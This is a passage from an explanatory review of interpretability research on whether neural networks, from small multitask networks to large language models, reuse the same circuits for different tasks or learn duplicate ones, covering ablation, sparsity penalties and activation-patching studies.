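Csordás and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about reuse. In their most direct test, they gave a network four two-digit numbers, a, b, c and d, and required it to output a+b and c+d. Only the last two digits of each sum counted, so 58+67 gave 25. Each pair of numbers had its own input and output units. Both pairs involved the same operation and range of numbers, so the network could have used one adder for both.

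They trained feedforward networks, in which signals pass through the layers once, and LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network. They gave the feedforward networks one pair at a time, because a single adder could not handle both at once. They then used learned weight masks to find the weights sufficient for each sum. The two sets of weights hardly overlapped. The table below gives the average accuracy after they removed all the weights found for a+b.

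| Network | Accuracy on a+b | Accuracy on c+d |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM | 2% | 100% |

Guessing would give 1%. Removing the weights for c+d had the reverse effect. This double dissociation is strong evidence that the network learned two copies of the same function.

Because the pairs have separate input and output units, the test may only have cut the connections to a shared adder. Csordás and colleagues therefore kept the input and output weights needed for the full task and removed weights only from the hidden layers. The LSTM still scored 16% on a+b and 97% on c+d. The feedforward network scored 7% and 62%, so its adders were also separate, but less cleanly than the LSTM's.

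In another variant, the researchers kept every input and output weight, including those that the masks had discarded. Removing the hidden weights for one sum then left both sums about 90% accurate. The networks apparently contained spare subnetworks that could take over, though the researchers could not explain why. The networks may therefore contain more than two adders.

The method might also be biased against finding shared parts. To test this, Csordás and colleagues copied the input and output weights of one pair over those of the other, so that the hidden layers received both pairs in the same form. The masks then showed almost complete sharing in the hidden layers. This also shows that a single adder was a workable solution that training had not found.

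### Sharing follows inputs and outputs

A companion experiment reversed the arrangement by using the same input and output units for two different functions. The network received two numbers and an instruction to add or multiply them. A modular network should have separated the two operations, and this one partly did. The operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

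The separation was incomplete. Removing the addition weights from the feedforward network reduced accuracy to 13% on addition and 69% on multiplication. In the LSTM, the same procedure reduced accuracy to 2% on addition and 6% on multiplication. When the researchers kept only the addition weights and gave the networks multiplication problems, the feedforward network tended to add the numbers instead, which suggests a fairly self-contained adder. The LSTM tended to give answers that were neither the sum nor the product.

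In these experiments, the networks shared more parts between different operations that used the same inputs and outputs than between identical operations that used separate ones. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are located than on how similar the functions are.

They found further duplication when a network learned tasks in sequence. Each task was to recognise handwritten digits after a different scrambling of the pixels. The researchers gave every task a fresh first layer, which could undo the scrambling, and froze the later weights that earlier tasks had used. The later layers could in principle have been shared completely, but the networks shared less than 20% of those weights while they had free capacity, and shared more only when it ran out. Sharing rose considerably when the researchers initially set the masks to favour old weights.

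Saxe and colleagues also scrambled the pixels of digits, and their networks found the shared solution. However, they trained the tasks together and set the gates so that different scramblings led into a common pathway. The double-addition network starts without such a pathway. Its starting weights are random, so the digits of a and the digits of c reach the hidden layers as unrelated patterns, and weights that learn to add one kind of pattern are of little use for the other. Before it could share an adder, the network would have to encode both pairs in the same way, and the loss does not reward that. Csordás and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that networks have difficulty representing data in the same way when it arrives by different routes.

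The same reasoning helps explain why Driscoll and colleagues found so much reuse. All their tasks had the same output units, and most could use the same stimulus inputs, so every task could use the memory ring from the beginning. Separate inputs did not always prevent sharing, since two tasks used different modalities and different units to process the stimulus but stored the result in the same ring. Both tasks had to respond through the same outputs, which may have created the pressure to share. Double addition uses separate inputs and separate outputs, so it cannot show which matters more.

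Common inputs and outputs were not enough for reuse on their own either. The delayed anti task and the immediate response task had the same inputs and outputs but did not appear to share motifs. In these networks, reuse seems to require both a similar computation and an easy way for each task to reach the part that performs it.

### When single units hide the modules

The 2019 experiment found few clusters in networks with tanh units, but these networks may still have been modular. Driscoll and colleagues found similar relationships between tasks in tanh networks, although the groups did not line up with individual units.

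Their explanation depends on the sign of the activity. Two motifs that might interfere need to occupy directions at right angles, which means that the products of their activities, unit by unit, must add up to zero. If activity cannot be negative, this is possible only when no unit is active in both, as with (1, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 1). Separate motifs then need separate units. A tanh unit can be negative, so (1, 1) and (1, −1) are also at right angles, although both use both units. (Their training also penalised activity, which encourages the use of few units.)

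In October 2026, Saha and colleagues tested this idea by ablation. They trained networks with 256 units on 11 of these tasks and compared the anti task with a task that asks which of two stimuli is stronger. For each unit, they calculated

(V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B),

where V_A and V_B are the variances of its activity in the two tasks. They counted a unit as specialised if the result was above 0.5 or below −0.5, which means that its variance in one task was more than three times that in the other. By this measure, 74% of units were specialised in softplus networks and only 30% in tanh networks.

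That result describes activity, at level 1. The ablation score is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones, with negative results counted as zero. In the softplus networks, the score was already 0.59 for groups of single units, and it rose to 0.73 after the axes were rotated. In the tanh networks, it was zero for single units and rose only when the axes were rotated or skewed. Examining the tanh networks one unit at a time would therefore have missed much of the separation in them.

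In a second experiment, ten tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour and had to report whichever one the context required. They were 87% accurate on both. Removing the motion subspace reduced accuracy to 51% on motion and 84% on colour. Removing the colour subspace reduced it to 85% on motion and 56% on colour. The smaller drop on the targeted task was 31 points and the larger drop on the other task was 4, giving a score of about 0.28 after rounding. Here, rotating the axes alone separated the tasks very little, and the separation appeared only with skewed axes.

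The same networks show why activity is weak evidence. One direction in their internal space predicted the strength of the motion and another predicted the colour, each accounting for about three quarters of the variation, but removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Each flexible search starts from the result of a stricter one and keeps the best version it finds, so it should improve somewhat on that result. To check whether the search itself had created the separation, Saha and colleagues repeated the motion and colour experiment with random transformations that distorted the space to the same degree. These scored 0.001 on average, compared with 0.26 for the learned transformations. Fitting the transformation to shuffled answers gave a score of 0.01.

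They also applied the method to tasks that should share parts. One pair was the comparison task and a version with a delay, and another was the comparison task and a version that required the network to ignore one modality. Even with the most favourable settings, the scores never exceeded about 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. Reuse would produce low scores, because if both tasks need the same comparison, no ablation can destroy the simpler task and spare the more complex one. But the scores would also be low if the parts were separate and the search failed to find them, so they do not show that one operation serves both tasks.

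The reanalysis therefore gives level 2 evidence for specialisation, but less evidence about reuse. It also shows that some negative findings are much weaker than they appeared. If silencing groups of units fails to separate two functions, that shows only that the network is not modular in its units. Clean separations do not have this weakness. Csordás and colleagues removed the weights for one addition and left the other working, and no change of axes could turn those two adders into one. But in their LSTM that seemed to mix addition with multiplication, a search through rotated directions might still separate the two operations.

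## Which training conditions favour separate, reusable parts?

In the small networks described so far, tasks tended to share parts when they had common inputs and outputs, and to get separate copies otherwise. Researchers have also tried changing the goals, the penalty on connections, the wiring and the size of the network. Several of these changes give networks more specialised parts, but it is much less clear that they lead a network to use one part for several tasks.

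### Changing goals and costly connections

Early answers came from simulated evolution, in which an algorithm randomly changes the networks in a population and keeps the variants that perform best. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) found that evolution could produce modular networks when the goals kept changing but shared subgoals. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) found that selecting for less wiring could also produce modular networks.

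The adder example suggests why either condition might help. Suppose the goal alternates between (a+b)×c and (a+b)−c. A network that computes a+b in one place can adapt to each change by altering only what it does with the sum. One that computes a×c + b×c has to alter more, so it will probably perform badly for longer after every change. If the goal never changed, the two networks could be equally good.

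If a network is penalised for each connection, evolution tends to remove connections between parts that don't need to exchange information, because those connections add to the penalty without improving performance. A second adder would also need its own connections, so in principle the penalty could favour reuse as well as separation.

### A penalty on weights

*Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) applies a similar penalty in gradient training. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 127 and written as seven binary digits. It must compute the last seven binary digits of a+b, ab, a², b² and a(a+b) all at once. The five tasks share the inputs and three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units, but each has its own output units.

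The researchers add an L1 penalty to the loss, proportional to the absolute size of the weights. Ordinary weight decay, or L2, penalises their squares instead. Suppose one weight contributes ½(w − 0.1)² to the loss, so its best value without a penalty is 0.1. Adding 0.2|w| moves the best value to exactly 0, while adding 0.2w² moves it only to 0.07. If the best value had been 1, L1 would have reduced it to 0.8 and L2 to 0.71. L1 therefore removes weak weights and keeps strong ones, whereas L2 shrinks them all in proportion.

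To find out what each weight does, Shi and colleagues switch it off and measure how much the output for each task changes. They keep the most important quarter of the weights in each layer for each task, leaving out any with almost no effect, and calculate how far each weight's importance is concentrated on one task. If pᵣ is the share that comes from task r, the weight's score is

z = (Σpᵣ² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5).

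A weight's score, z, is 1 if it matters to only one task, 0.375 if it matters equally to two, and 0 if it matters equally to all five. A layer's specialisation score, M, is the average z of its weights, with more important weights counting for more.

The researchers trained 30 networks at each penalty strength. In the deepest block of hidden weights, the median M was 0.28 without a penalty, 0.48 at strength 1 and 0.88 at strength 5. Doubling the strength to 10 did not raise it further (0.87). A weight would score 0.88 if about 95% of its importance came from one task and the rest from another. The weights specialised gradually. At strength 5, M was 0.52 after the first 1,000 passes through the training data and took up to another 4,000 to reach 0.88.

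The earliest block stayed only weakly specialised at every penalty strength. This may be because all five tasks take the same digits as input but use different output units. Shi and colleagues suggest that an L1 penalty separates tasks more easily in later layers, where the signals that matter to different tasks are easier to tell apart. An L2 penalty of strength 5 produced much less specialisation in the deeper layers.

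The researchers also kept only the weights selected for one task and set the others to zero. The remaining network still did that task reasonably well but did worse on the others. They found similar patterns with logical operations and pictures of digits, and in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Under a strong penalty, most weights had almost no effect, so these parts could be very small. In one network, the part for a(a+b) contained about 1% of the weights.

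However, the parts were not always very selective. In another experiment, the researchers gave one task five times its normal weight in the loss. They compared each part's accuracy on its own task with its average accuracy on the other four, both as fractions of the full network's accuracy. The difference was about 0.16 to 0.19 when they emphasised ab or a(a+b), and much smaller when they emphasised a² or b². Accuracy is the share of correct binary digits, so random guesses score 50%, which limits how large the difference can be.

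Emphasising ab or a(a+b) also improved accuracy on all five tasks. Emphasising a² or b² improved accuracy on that task but reduced it on the others, and emphasising a+b made even addition less accurate. Giving a task more weight therefore doesn't reliably give it a better or more separate part.

### Rebuilding a(a+b) from its parts

Shi and colleagues then tested whether the parts could work together. They made a separate copy of the network for each part, with every weight outside that part set to zero. They gave a and b to the addition part, rounded its output to binary digits, and passed the result and a to the multiplication part. If a = 5 and b = 3, the addition part should output 8, and the multiplication part should output 8×5 = 40.

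In another route to the same answer, the squaring part calculated a² (25), the multiplication part calculated ab (15), and the addition part added the results. Neither route involved retraining. Both were fairly accurate even in networks trained without a penalty, and at penalty strengths 5 and 10 both matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on a(a+b).

This is good evidence that the parts add and multiply, because they still worked when their inputs came from other parts. It is much weaker evidence of reuse. The original network had already learned a(a+b) as one of its five tasks, so the experiment did not test a new skill. The researchers also connected the parts by hand. Because every answer has only seven binary digits, each intermediate result was in the range and format that the next part had seen in training. Two separate networks, one trained to add and the other to multiply,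 could pass the same test.

The experiment also does not show whether the original network uses its adder when it calculates a(a+b). Researchers could test this by deleting the weights selected for a+b and checking whether the network then fails at a(a+b) but can still calculate ab and a².

### Limiting the connections between groups

With an L1 penalty, training determines which connections are removed. Researchers can instead divide the network in advance, but Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, found that this produces specialised parts only when the division is nearly complete. They connected two groups of 100 recurrent units and gave each group a different handwritten digit. The network had to identify one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each group needed information only about whether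 the other group's digit was odd or even, so it could specialise in recognising its own.

Béna and Goodman varied the fraction p of the possible connections between the groups that were present. In this design, structural modularity is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

which is 0 when every connection is present and approaches 0.5 when almost none are. They measured specialisation in three ways, each comparing how closely a group was associated with its own digit and with the other group's digit. One method retrained a small output layer to name each digit, another found the weights most useful for naming it, and the third measured how much the group's activity depended on it.

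The groups showed little or no specialisation at a Q of 0.35, where p, the share of possible connections that are present, is about 18%. On two of the measures, specialisation began to rise only when p fell below 1%, or 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. On the measure based on weights, it rose earlier but was not substantial until p was below about 11%. Presumably, even a few hundred connections can carry much more than the single bit the task requires, and the loss does not penalise a group for using the extra information.

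*Growing Brains* (2023) gives each unit a position in space, adds a penalty that favours short connections, and lets the training algorithm swap units. In a recurrent network that learned a set of compositional tasks, units with similar functions ended up close together and connected to one another. The network also balanced accuracy and sparsity better than one with an L1 penalty. Its structural and functional clusters formed together, whereas in Béna and Goodman's networks the structure came first and often had no effect on function.

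### More tasks and less room

The tasks a network learns can also make it more modular. In *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that recurrent networks became more modular when they learned several tasks or learned incrementally than when they learned a single task. They also linked modularity to the network's capacity and to how its connections grew.

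According to Shi and colleagues' summary, Wu and colleagues then tested whether the resulting wiring was useful on its own by keeping the learned pattern of connections but resetting the weights. Networks with this wiring learned better afterwards, particularly when capacity was limited. Because resetting the weights erases any procedures the network has learned, the experiment shows that a modular layout can be reused, but not that a particular procedure can.

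The effect of capacity on reuse is less consistent. Limited capacity increased sharing in Csordás and colleagues' sequential tasks, but Driscoll and colleagues' networks shared memory rings even when they had plenty of capacity.

### The case against ordinary training

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, propose that ordinary gradient training usually leads to a "fractured entangled representation" rather than clean, reusable parts. "Fractured" means that the network has several disconnected versions of what should be one function. "Entangled" means that functions that should be independent affect one another. Their ideal is a "unified factored representation", in which the network learns each function once and keeps it separate from the others.

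Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by taking each pixel's position and returning its colour. Visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks behind them to produce the next set. The networks started small and could gain units and connections. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

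Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same architecture as the evolved one, gave it random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two networks' pictures look identical. Each unit has an activity level for every pixel, so the researchers could also draw each unit's activity as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and distinct units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the units form an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers.

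Symmetry is a form of reuse here. If an early unit responds in the same way to positions x and −x, later layers can use the same weights to draw both sides of the face. Otherwise, the network has to learn each side separately, as the networks of Csordás and colleagues did with two additions. Kumar and colleagues also varied the weights one at a time. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas in the trained network it distorted the picture in meaningless ways.

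The order of learning may matter. The evolved skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a skull, so later features could build on that symmetry. The trained network instead learned the finished picture directly. If so, a network taught arithmetic and calculus at the same time might develop separate, makeshift arithmetic for calculus before its general arithmetic was good enough to use.

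### Limits of the comparison

The two skull networks differ in much more than the use of gradient descent. The evolved network grew gradually, had no fixed target and depended on human choices at every step. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed target may matter more than the learning algorithm. When earlier researchers used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, the resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals.

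The choice of pictures may also favour evolution. The main text concentrates on the skull and includes similar analyses of two other Picbreeder images. Visitors had bred all three through networks of this kind. They probably preferred networks whose offspring varied in interesting ways, so it is not surprising that changing the weights has meaningful effects.

Each network also learned only one picture, so its training lacked the pressure to share parts that comes from learning many tasks. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether training on many skulls would lead a network to learn symmetry once. They also consider whether a different choice of axes might reveal hidden order in the trained network. Neither a standard change of axes nor random changes to many weights at once revealed any, but these checks do not rule it out, since Saha and colleagues had to search for suitable axes in their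 tanh networks.

The evidence from language models is more tentative. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers three times out of three, but got the total wrong all three times with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They infer that it used different procedures for different objects. But a single addition procedure would make the same mistakes if the model encoded the numbers of animals badly. GPT-4 did not have this problem, and we can't tell from its answers alone whether it had one addition procedure or several.

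### Testing what unified representations are good for

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, began with the function y = |x|. They built one network by hand that adds max(0, x) and max(0, −x), so both sides of the function share the weights after the sum. They trained other networks to fit the function in the usual way. They then retrained all the networks on positive x only, changing the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back 20 times, and measured how well they still handled negative x.

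The hand-built network forgot much less than the trained ones, as long as the slope changed in at least five small steps. It lost this advantage when the new target was a saw-tooth wave, which lacks the same symmetry. Evolved Picbreeder networks also forgot less than trained ones after retraining on part of a picture.

Resistance to forgetting is useful, but it does not prove reuse. A network with completely separate halves for positive and negative numbers would also forget nothing, because retraining one half would not affect the other. The trained networks must therefore have been entangled, but the test cannot show whether they were also fractured.

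Lehman and Stanley also added spare units to the evolved networks, with connections so weak that the pictures did not change at first. The more units they added, the more the networks forgot. Lehman and Stanley suggest that retraining turned the spare units into new features that did not follow the existing organisation.

Other researchers have tried to get better representations from gradient descent itself. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the special wiring of an evolved network, randomised its other weights and trained it again. Some of its units became symmetric. They also trained densely connected networks and, when two units in the same layer had very similar activity, removed one of them. They repeated this process, retraining after each round, and one network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343. Removing similar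 units is close to consolidation, since the remaining unit takes over the work of both.

To score the result, Do and colleagues changed each remaining weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the share of weights for which it did. This measure is crude, because a weight that hardly affects the picture also counts towards the score. Removing similar units always scored above zero, while three other ways of removing the same number of weights scored zero on every picture. The best network depth varied by picture, and shallower or deeper networks scored lower.

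*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) uses a second network to encourage regularity. The second network learns to compress and reconstruct the main network's activity, and the main network is penalised when its activity is hard to reconstruct. In networks that drew a butterfly, this produced visibly more regular units. A small transformer learning division modulo 97, where answers wrap around at 97, needed about one-twelfth as many training steps to solve unseen problems as it did with weight decay alone. Gradient descent can therefore find more regular solutions if the loss rewards them, but a regular solution does not necessarily use the same part for several tasks.

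### Specialisation does not imply reuse

These studies show the clearest experimental effects on specialisation. An L1 penalty makes individual deep weights matter mostly for a single task, and dividing the wiring almost completely makes each group specialise in its own digit. The evidence for reuse comes mainly from experiments in which tasks shared pathways (Saxe and colleagues) or outputs (Driscoll and colleagues).

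Separateness and reuse can even conflict. Suppose a network uses one adder for both a+b and a(a+b), and the adder's weights matter equally to both tasks. On Shi and colleagues' measure, those weights score 0.375. If the network instead learns a separate adder for each task, every weight in both adders scores 1. The measure therefore rises when a network replaces reuse with duplication. A score of 0.88 in the deepest block leaves little room for an important shared adder there, so any substantial reuse would have to occur in earlier layers.

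Kumar and colleagues raise a similar concern that several experts in a mixture-of-experts model might each have to learn the same principle. An L1 penalty could still discourage such copies, because two adders usually need more weights than one. To test this, researchers would have to count the adders in networks trained with and without the penalty, for example by repeating the double-addition experiment at several penalty strengths.

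## Do large language models use the same circuits for different tasks?

Large language models use many of the same components for different tasks, but researchers have rarely shown that those components perform the same operation each time. The largest components appear in the circuits of almost every task. Individual neurons appear in fewer circuits, and related tasks share more of them than unrelated tasks do. The best evidence that a model reuses a particular operation comes from copying and arithmetic.

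We would expect large language models to share some circuits between tasks. Small networks tended to share parts between tasks that had inputs and outputs in common, and a language model does every task by reading text and predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). But similar tasks can still involve different tokens, such as "7" and "seven", so a model could in principle learn to add digits and number words separately.

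### How researchers find circuits in a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads carry information between tokens. Each head assigns weights to the tokens so far and copies information mainly from those with the highest weights. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks process each token separately, using thousands of neurons. A model has many more heads than MLP blocks, but each block is much larger than a head.

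To find a circuit, researchers usually apply activation patching to two prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as "2+5=" and "2+6=". They copy a component's output from the second prompt into the model's run on the first. If this moves the answer from 7 towards 8, the component carries some of the information that differs between the prompts.

A large model has too many neurons to test one by one, so researchers often estimate the effects instead. Attribution patching gives each neuron the score

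(activation on the original prompt − activation on the alternative) × gradient,

where the gradient measures how a small change in the activation would affect the model's preference for the original answer. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the original prompt and 0.5 on the alternative, and the gradient is 0.2, the estimated effect is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. A neuron with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, even if the model could not answer without it.

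### Copying names and colours

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gave the first clear case of a largely shared circuit. It compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a small model by today's standards. In the names task, the model reads a text such as "Anna and Tom went to the beach. Tom gave a towel to" and should continue with "Anna". In the colours task, it reads a solved example and then a list of three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must give the colour of one of them.

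Both tasks require the model to pick out an earlier word and copy it. The researchers traced the steps using path patching, a version of activation patching that measures one component's effect on a particular later one. They began with the heads that directly affected the answer and worked backwards.

| Step | Names task | Colours task |
|---|---|---|
| Find the repeated word | Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the second "Tom" | Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the second "pencil" |
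| Guide the choice | Inhibition heads steer later heads away from "Tom" | Content-gatherer heads pass on which object the question is about |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads attend to "Anna" and raise its probability | Mover heads attend to "blue" and raise its probability |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that came after it. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", the head helps the model predict "Curie". Researchers already had evidence that models use induction heads in many kinds of task. Merullo and colleagues asked whether a larger circuit, made of several kinds of head, could also be reused across tasks.

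In GPT-2 Medium, the circuits for the names and colours tasks contain 32 heads in total when only the most important 2% at each stage are kept. The tasks share 25 of these, or 78%. Only the names circuit includes three inhibition heads and a "negative mover" head, which lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, and only the colours circuit includes three content-gatherer heads. The model has 384 attention heads, so two random sets of the same sizes would share about two. In the smaller GPT-2 model, however, a circuit for judging which numbers are greater than a given one shares essentially no heads with the names circuit.

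GPT-2 Medium always preferred the right name, but it gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time. Its wrong answers were always one of the other two colours in the question. The three inhibition heads were active in the colours task too, but they attended to right and wrong colours alike. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

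That rise is not strong evidence by itself, because the researchers used the right answers to decide which colours to suppress. Changing only the negative mover raised accuracy to 78.1%, because that head directly lowers the probability of any token it attends to. The inhibition heads provide better evidence. Changing them alone raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads responded as expected from the names circuit. They attended less to the wrong colours, and their average contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

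The link between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore performs the same operation on colours as on names, which is level 3 evidence. But GPT-2 Medium does not use this link well in the colours task without help. Merullo and colleagues suggest that information about which object the question concerns arrives only after the layers that contain the inhibition heads. If so, the model has a reusable part but cannot get the right input to it in time. This resembles the suspicion of Csordás and colleagues that routing might be harder to learn than the operation itself.

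### Common procedure or common infrastructure?

Two tasks may share a component only because almost every task needs it, so overlap between them is hard to interpret without a comparison to other tasks.

Li and Subramani made this comparison with six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the names task, a multiple-choice version of the colours task, and easy and hard science questions. They studied five models with between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters, and built circuits from whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and from single neurons. For each example, they kept the most important 10% of units. A task's circuit contained the units kept for at least half of its examples.

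They used two methods to score importance. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, and RelP changes how the gradient passes through the network. The specificity gap in the table is the drop in accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

| Circuits | Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit (median) | Specificity gap |
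|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The component circuits were consistent from one example to the next but hardly specific to their tasks. The neuron circuits were specific, except in the names task, where ablating the circuit had no effect on accuracy, but they covered only a tiny part of what mattered in each example. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani also built circuits from features, which are learned patterns of activity that can involve many neurons. These circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

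The size of MLP blocks helps explain the difference. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. Each block in this model has 8,192 neurons, so two tasks could both depend on a block without using any of the same neurons. A shared block might contain one addition procedure that both tasks use, a separate one for each task, or none.

Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks do general work, such as storing knowledge, but they allow that a common core might contain procedures that many tasks reuse. To look for parts specific to one task, they divided each pair of circuits into shared and exclusive components. For every task except addition, removing the shared components did the most damage. Removing the components exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Addition therefore seems to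 have some components of its own, even at this coarse scale.

This objection applies less to the copying circuit in GPT-2 Medium, because the circuit consists only of attention heads, which are much smaller than MLP blocks, and Merullo and colleagues examined what the heads do. But attention heads can also perform general functions that many tasks need. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* reports that ablating eight heads chosen with symbolic prompts reduced accuracy on a natural-language task by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random heads. The eight chosen heads may only have helped to produce the yes-or-no answers that both tasks require.

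### Why the attribution method matters

Overlap also depends on how researchers decide which components are important. The importance scores from EAP-IG and RelP were weakly correlated (0.36), and the component circuits the two methods found for the same task overlapped less than those EAP-IG found for different tasks. A researcher who used only EAP-IG could therefore report that two tasks share most of their circuits, even though much of the overlap comes from the method.

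In Gemma 2 2B, two circuits could overlap heavily even if their tasks were unrelated. The model has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, and MLP blocks made up at least 93% of its average EAP-IG circuit. A circuit containing a tenth of the model's components would have 23. If two such circuits consisted entirely of MLP blocks, they would share at least 20, because each would leave out only three of the 26. Their Jaccard overlap would be at least 20/26, or 0.77.

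The main contrast between components and neurons appeared under both methods, so it is more reliable than any particular overlap score. Li and Subramani also followed one model, OLMo-2-1B, through training. Examples of the same task shared the most components during the first 32 billion tokens and fewer later. If training steadily consolidated similar procedures, we might expect this overlap to grow. But the decline is weak evidence against consolidation, because the model performed near chance on the tasks for most of its training.

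### Related tasks share more neurons

Li and Subramani's tasks were mostly unrelated, so we cannot infer from the low overlap between the tasks' neuron circuits whether similar tasks share neurons. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, compared 46 tasks from four domains in six models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks tested language, and 20 tested formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine tested reasoning about the physical world, and nine tested social reasoning, such as inferring how someone feels.

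The study used attribution patching to find the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task. Overlap, measured as the neurons two tasks shared divided by all the neurons important to either, averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. In a model with a million neurons, each task would have 1,000 important ones. Two tasks in the same domain would share about 230 of these, and two in different domains about 58, while two random sets would share only one on average. Most of the important neurons were different even for tasks in the same domain, but tasks in different domains still shared far more than expected by chance.

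Ablation separated the domains more clearly. Han and colleagues took the neurons that were important for one task, replaced their activity with its values on alternative prompts, and measured how much accuracy fell on another task. The average drop was 25.9% when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5% when they did not. Formal tasks largely determine the same-domain average because they make up 380 of its 580 comparisons. Within each domain, accuracy fell by 32.0% for formal tasks, 20.4% for language, 16.0% for physical reasoning and 7.9% for social reasoning.

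Shared vocabulary could explain some of the pattern, since social tasks mention people and physical tasks mention objects. Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis with GPT-2, which could represent such words but did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. Neuron overlap in GPT-2 distinguished language from everything else, but did not distinguish the three kinds of reasoning from one another. In the larger models, prompt similarity also did not fully account for the relationship between neuron overlap and domain.

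These results are good evidence of specialisation, and they show that related tasks depend on common neurons (level 2), but they do not identify a common procedure. Many of the formal tasks end with a number, for instance, so some shared neurons might produce numbers rather than calculate them. A domain such as formal reasoning is also much broader than an operation such as addition.

Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation reduces interference between different kinds of processing. They point out that it arose even though the models' loss does not directly penalise the number of active neurons.

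### The same sum in digits and words

Arithmetic allows a tighter comparison because researchers can vary how a problem looks and which operation it requires separately. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) varied both in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, which studied ten tasks in five models. The tasks included calculating expressions such as 2 × 1 + 3, calculating the same expressions written in words ("two times one plus three"), and writing expressions out in words without calculating them.

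The circuits for calculating in digits and in words were relatively similar. The circuits for calculating an expression and for spelling out the same expression were less similar, so circuits depended more on the task than on the input. A common answer format cannot fully explain the similarity between the calculation circuits, because one task gave answers in digits ("5") and the other in words ("five").

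Kisako and colleagues also tested whether one task's circuit could do another task. They kept the signals on the circuit's connections and replaced the signals on all other connections with those from an alternative prompt. The resulting score, called faithfulness, is

F = (m_circuit − m_alternative) / (m_original − m_alternative),

where m is the model's preference for the right answer. If this preference is 4 on the original prompt, −4 on the alternative and 2 when only the circuit is intact, F is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.75. A circuit that fully restores the preference scores 1.

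Arithmetic circuits did poorly on language tasks, and vice versa. This held even for two tasks that both involve working out structure: finding which part of an expression to calculate first, and finding the main word of the smallest phrase in a sentence. The models therefore do not seem to have a general procedure for both.

This separation is compatible with Li and Subramani's finding that component circuits are unspecific. Kisako and colleagues built circuits from connections, and two tasks can use the same components but route signals between them differently. Low overlap between connections also doesn't guarantee that circuits have different functions. Some circuits shared few connections but could still do each other's tasks, perhaps because a small number of connections accounted for much of their performance. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fixed-size circuit for spelling out expressions could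 also calculate them fairly well, possibly because it included connections that spelling did not need.

### Shared neurons and correct answers

If models use some of the same circuits for arithmetic in words as for arithmetic in digits, they should be more accurate on the problems where they reuse more of those circuits. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* tests this prediction in 13 models, using 2,000 addition and subtraction problems. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

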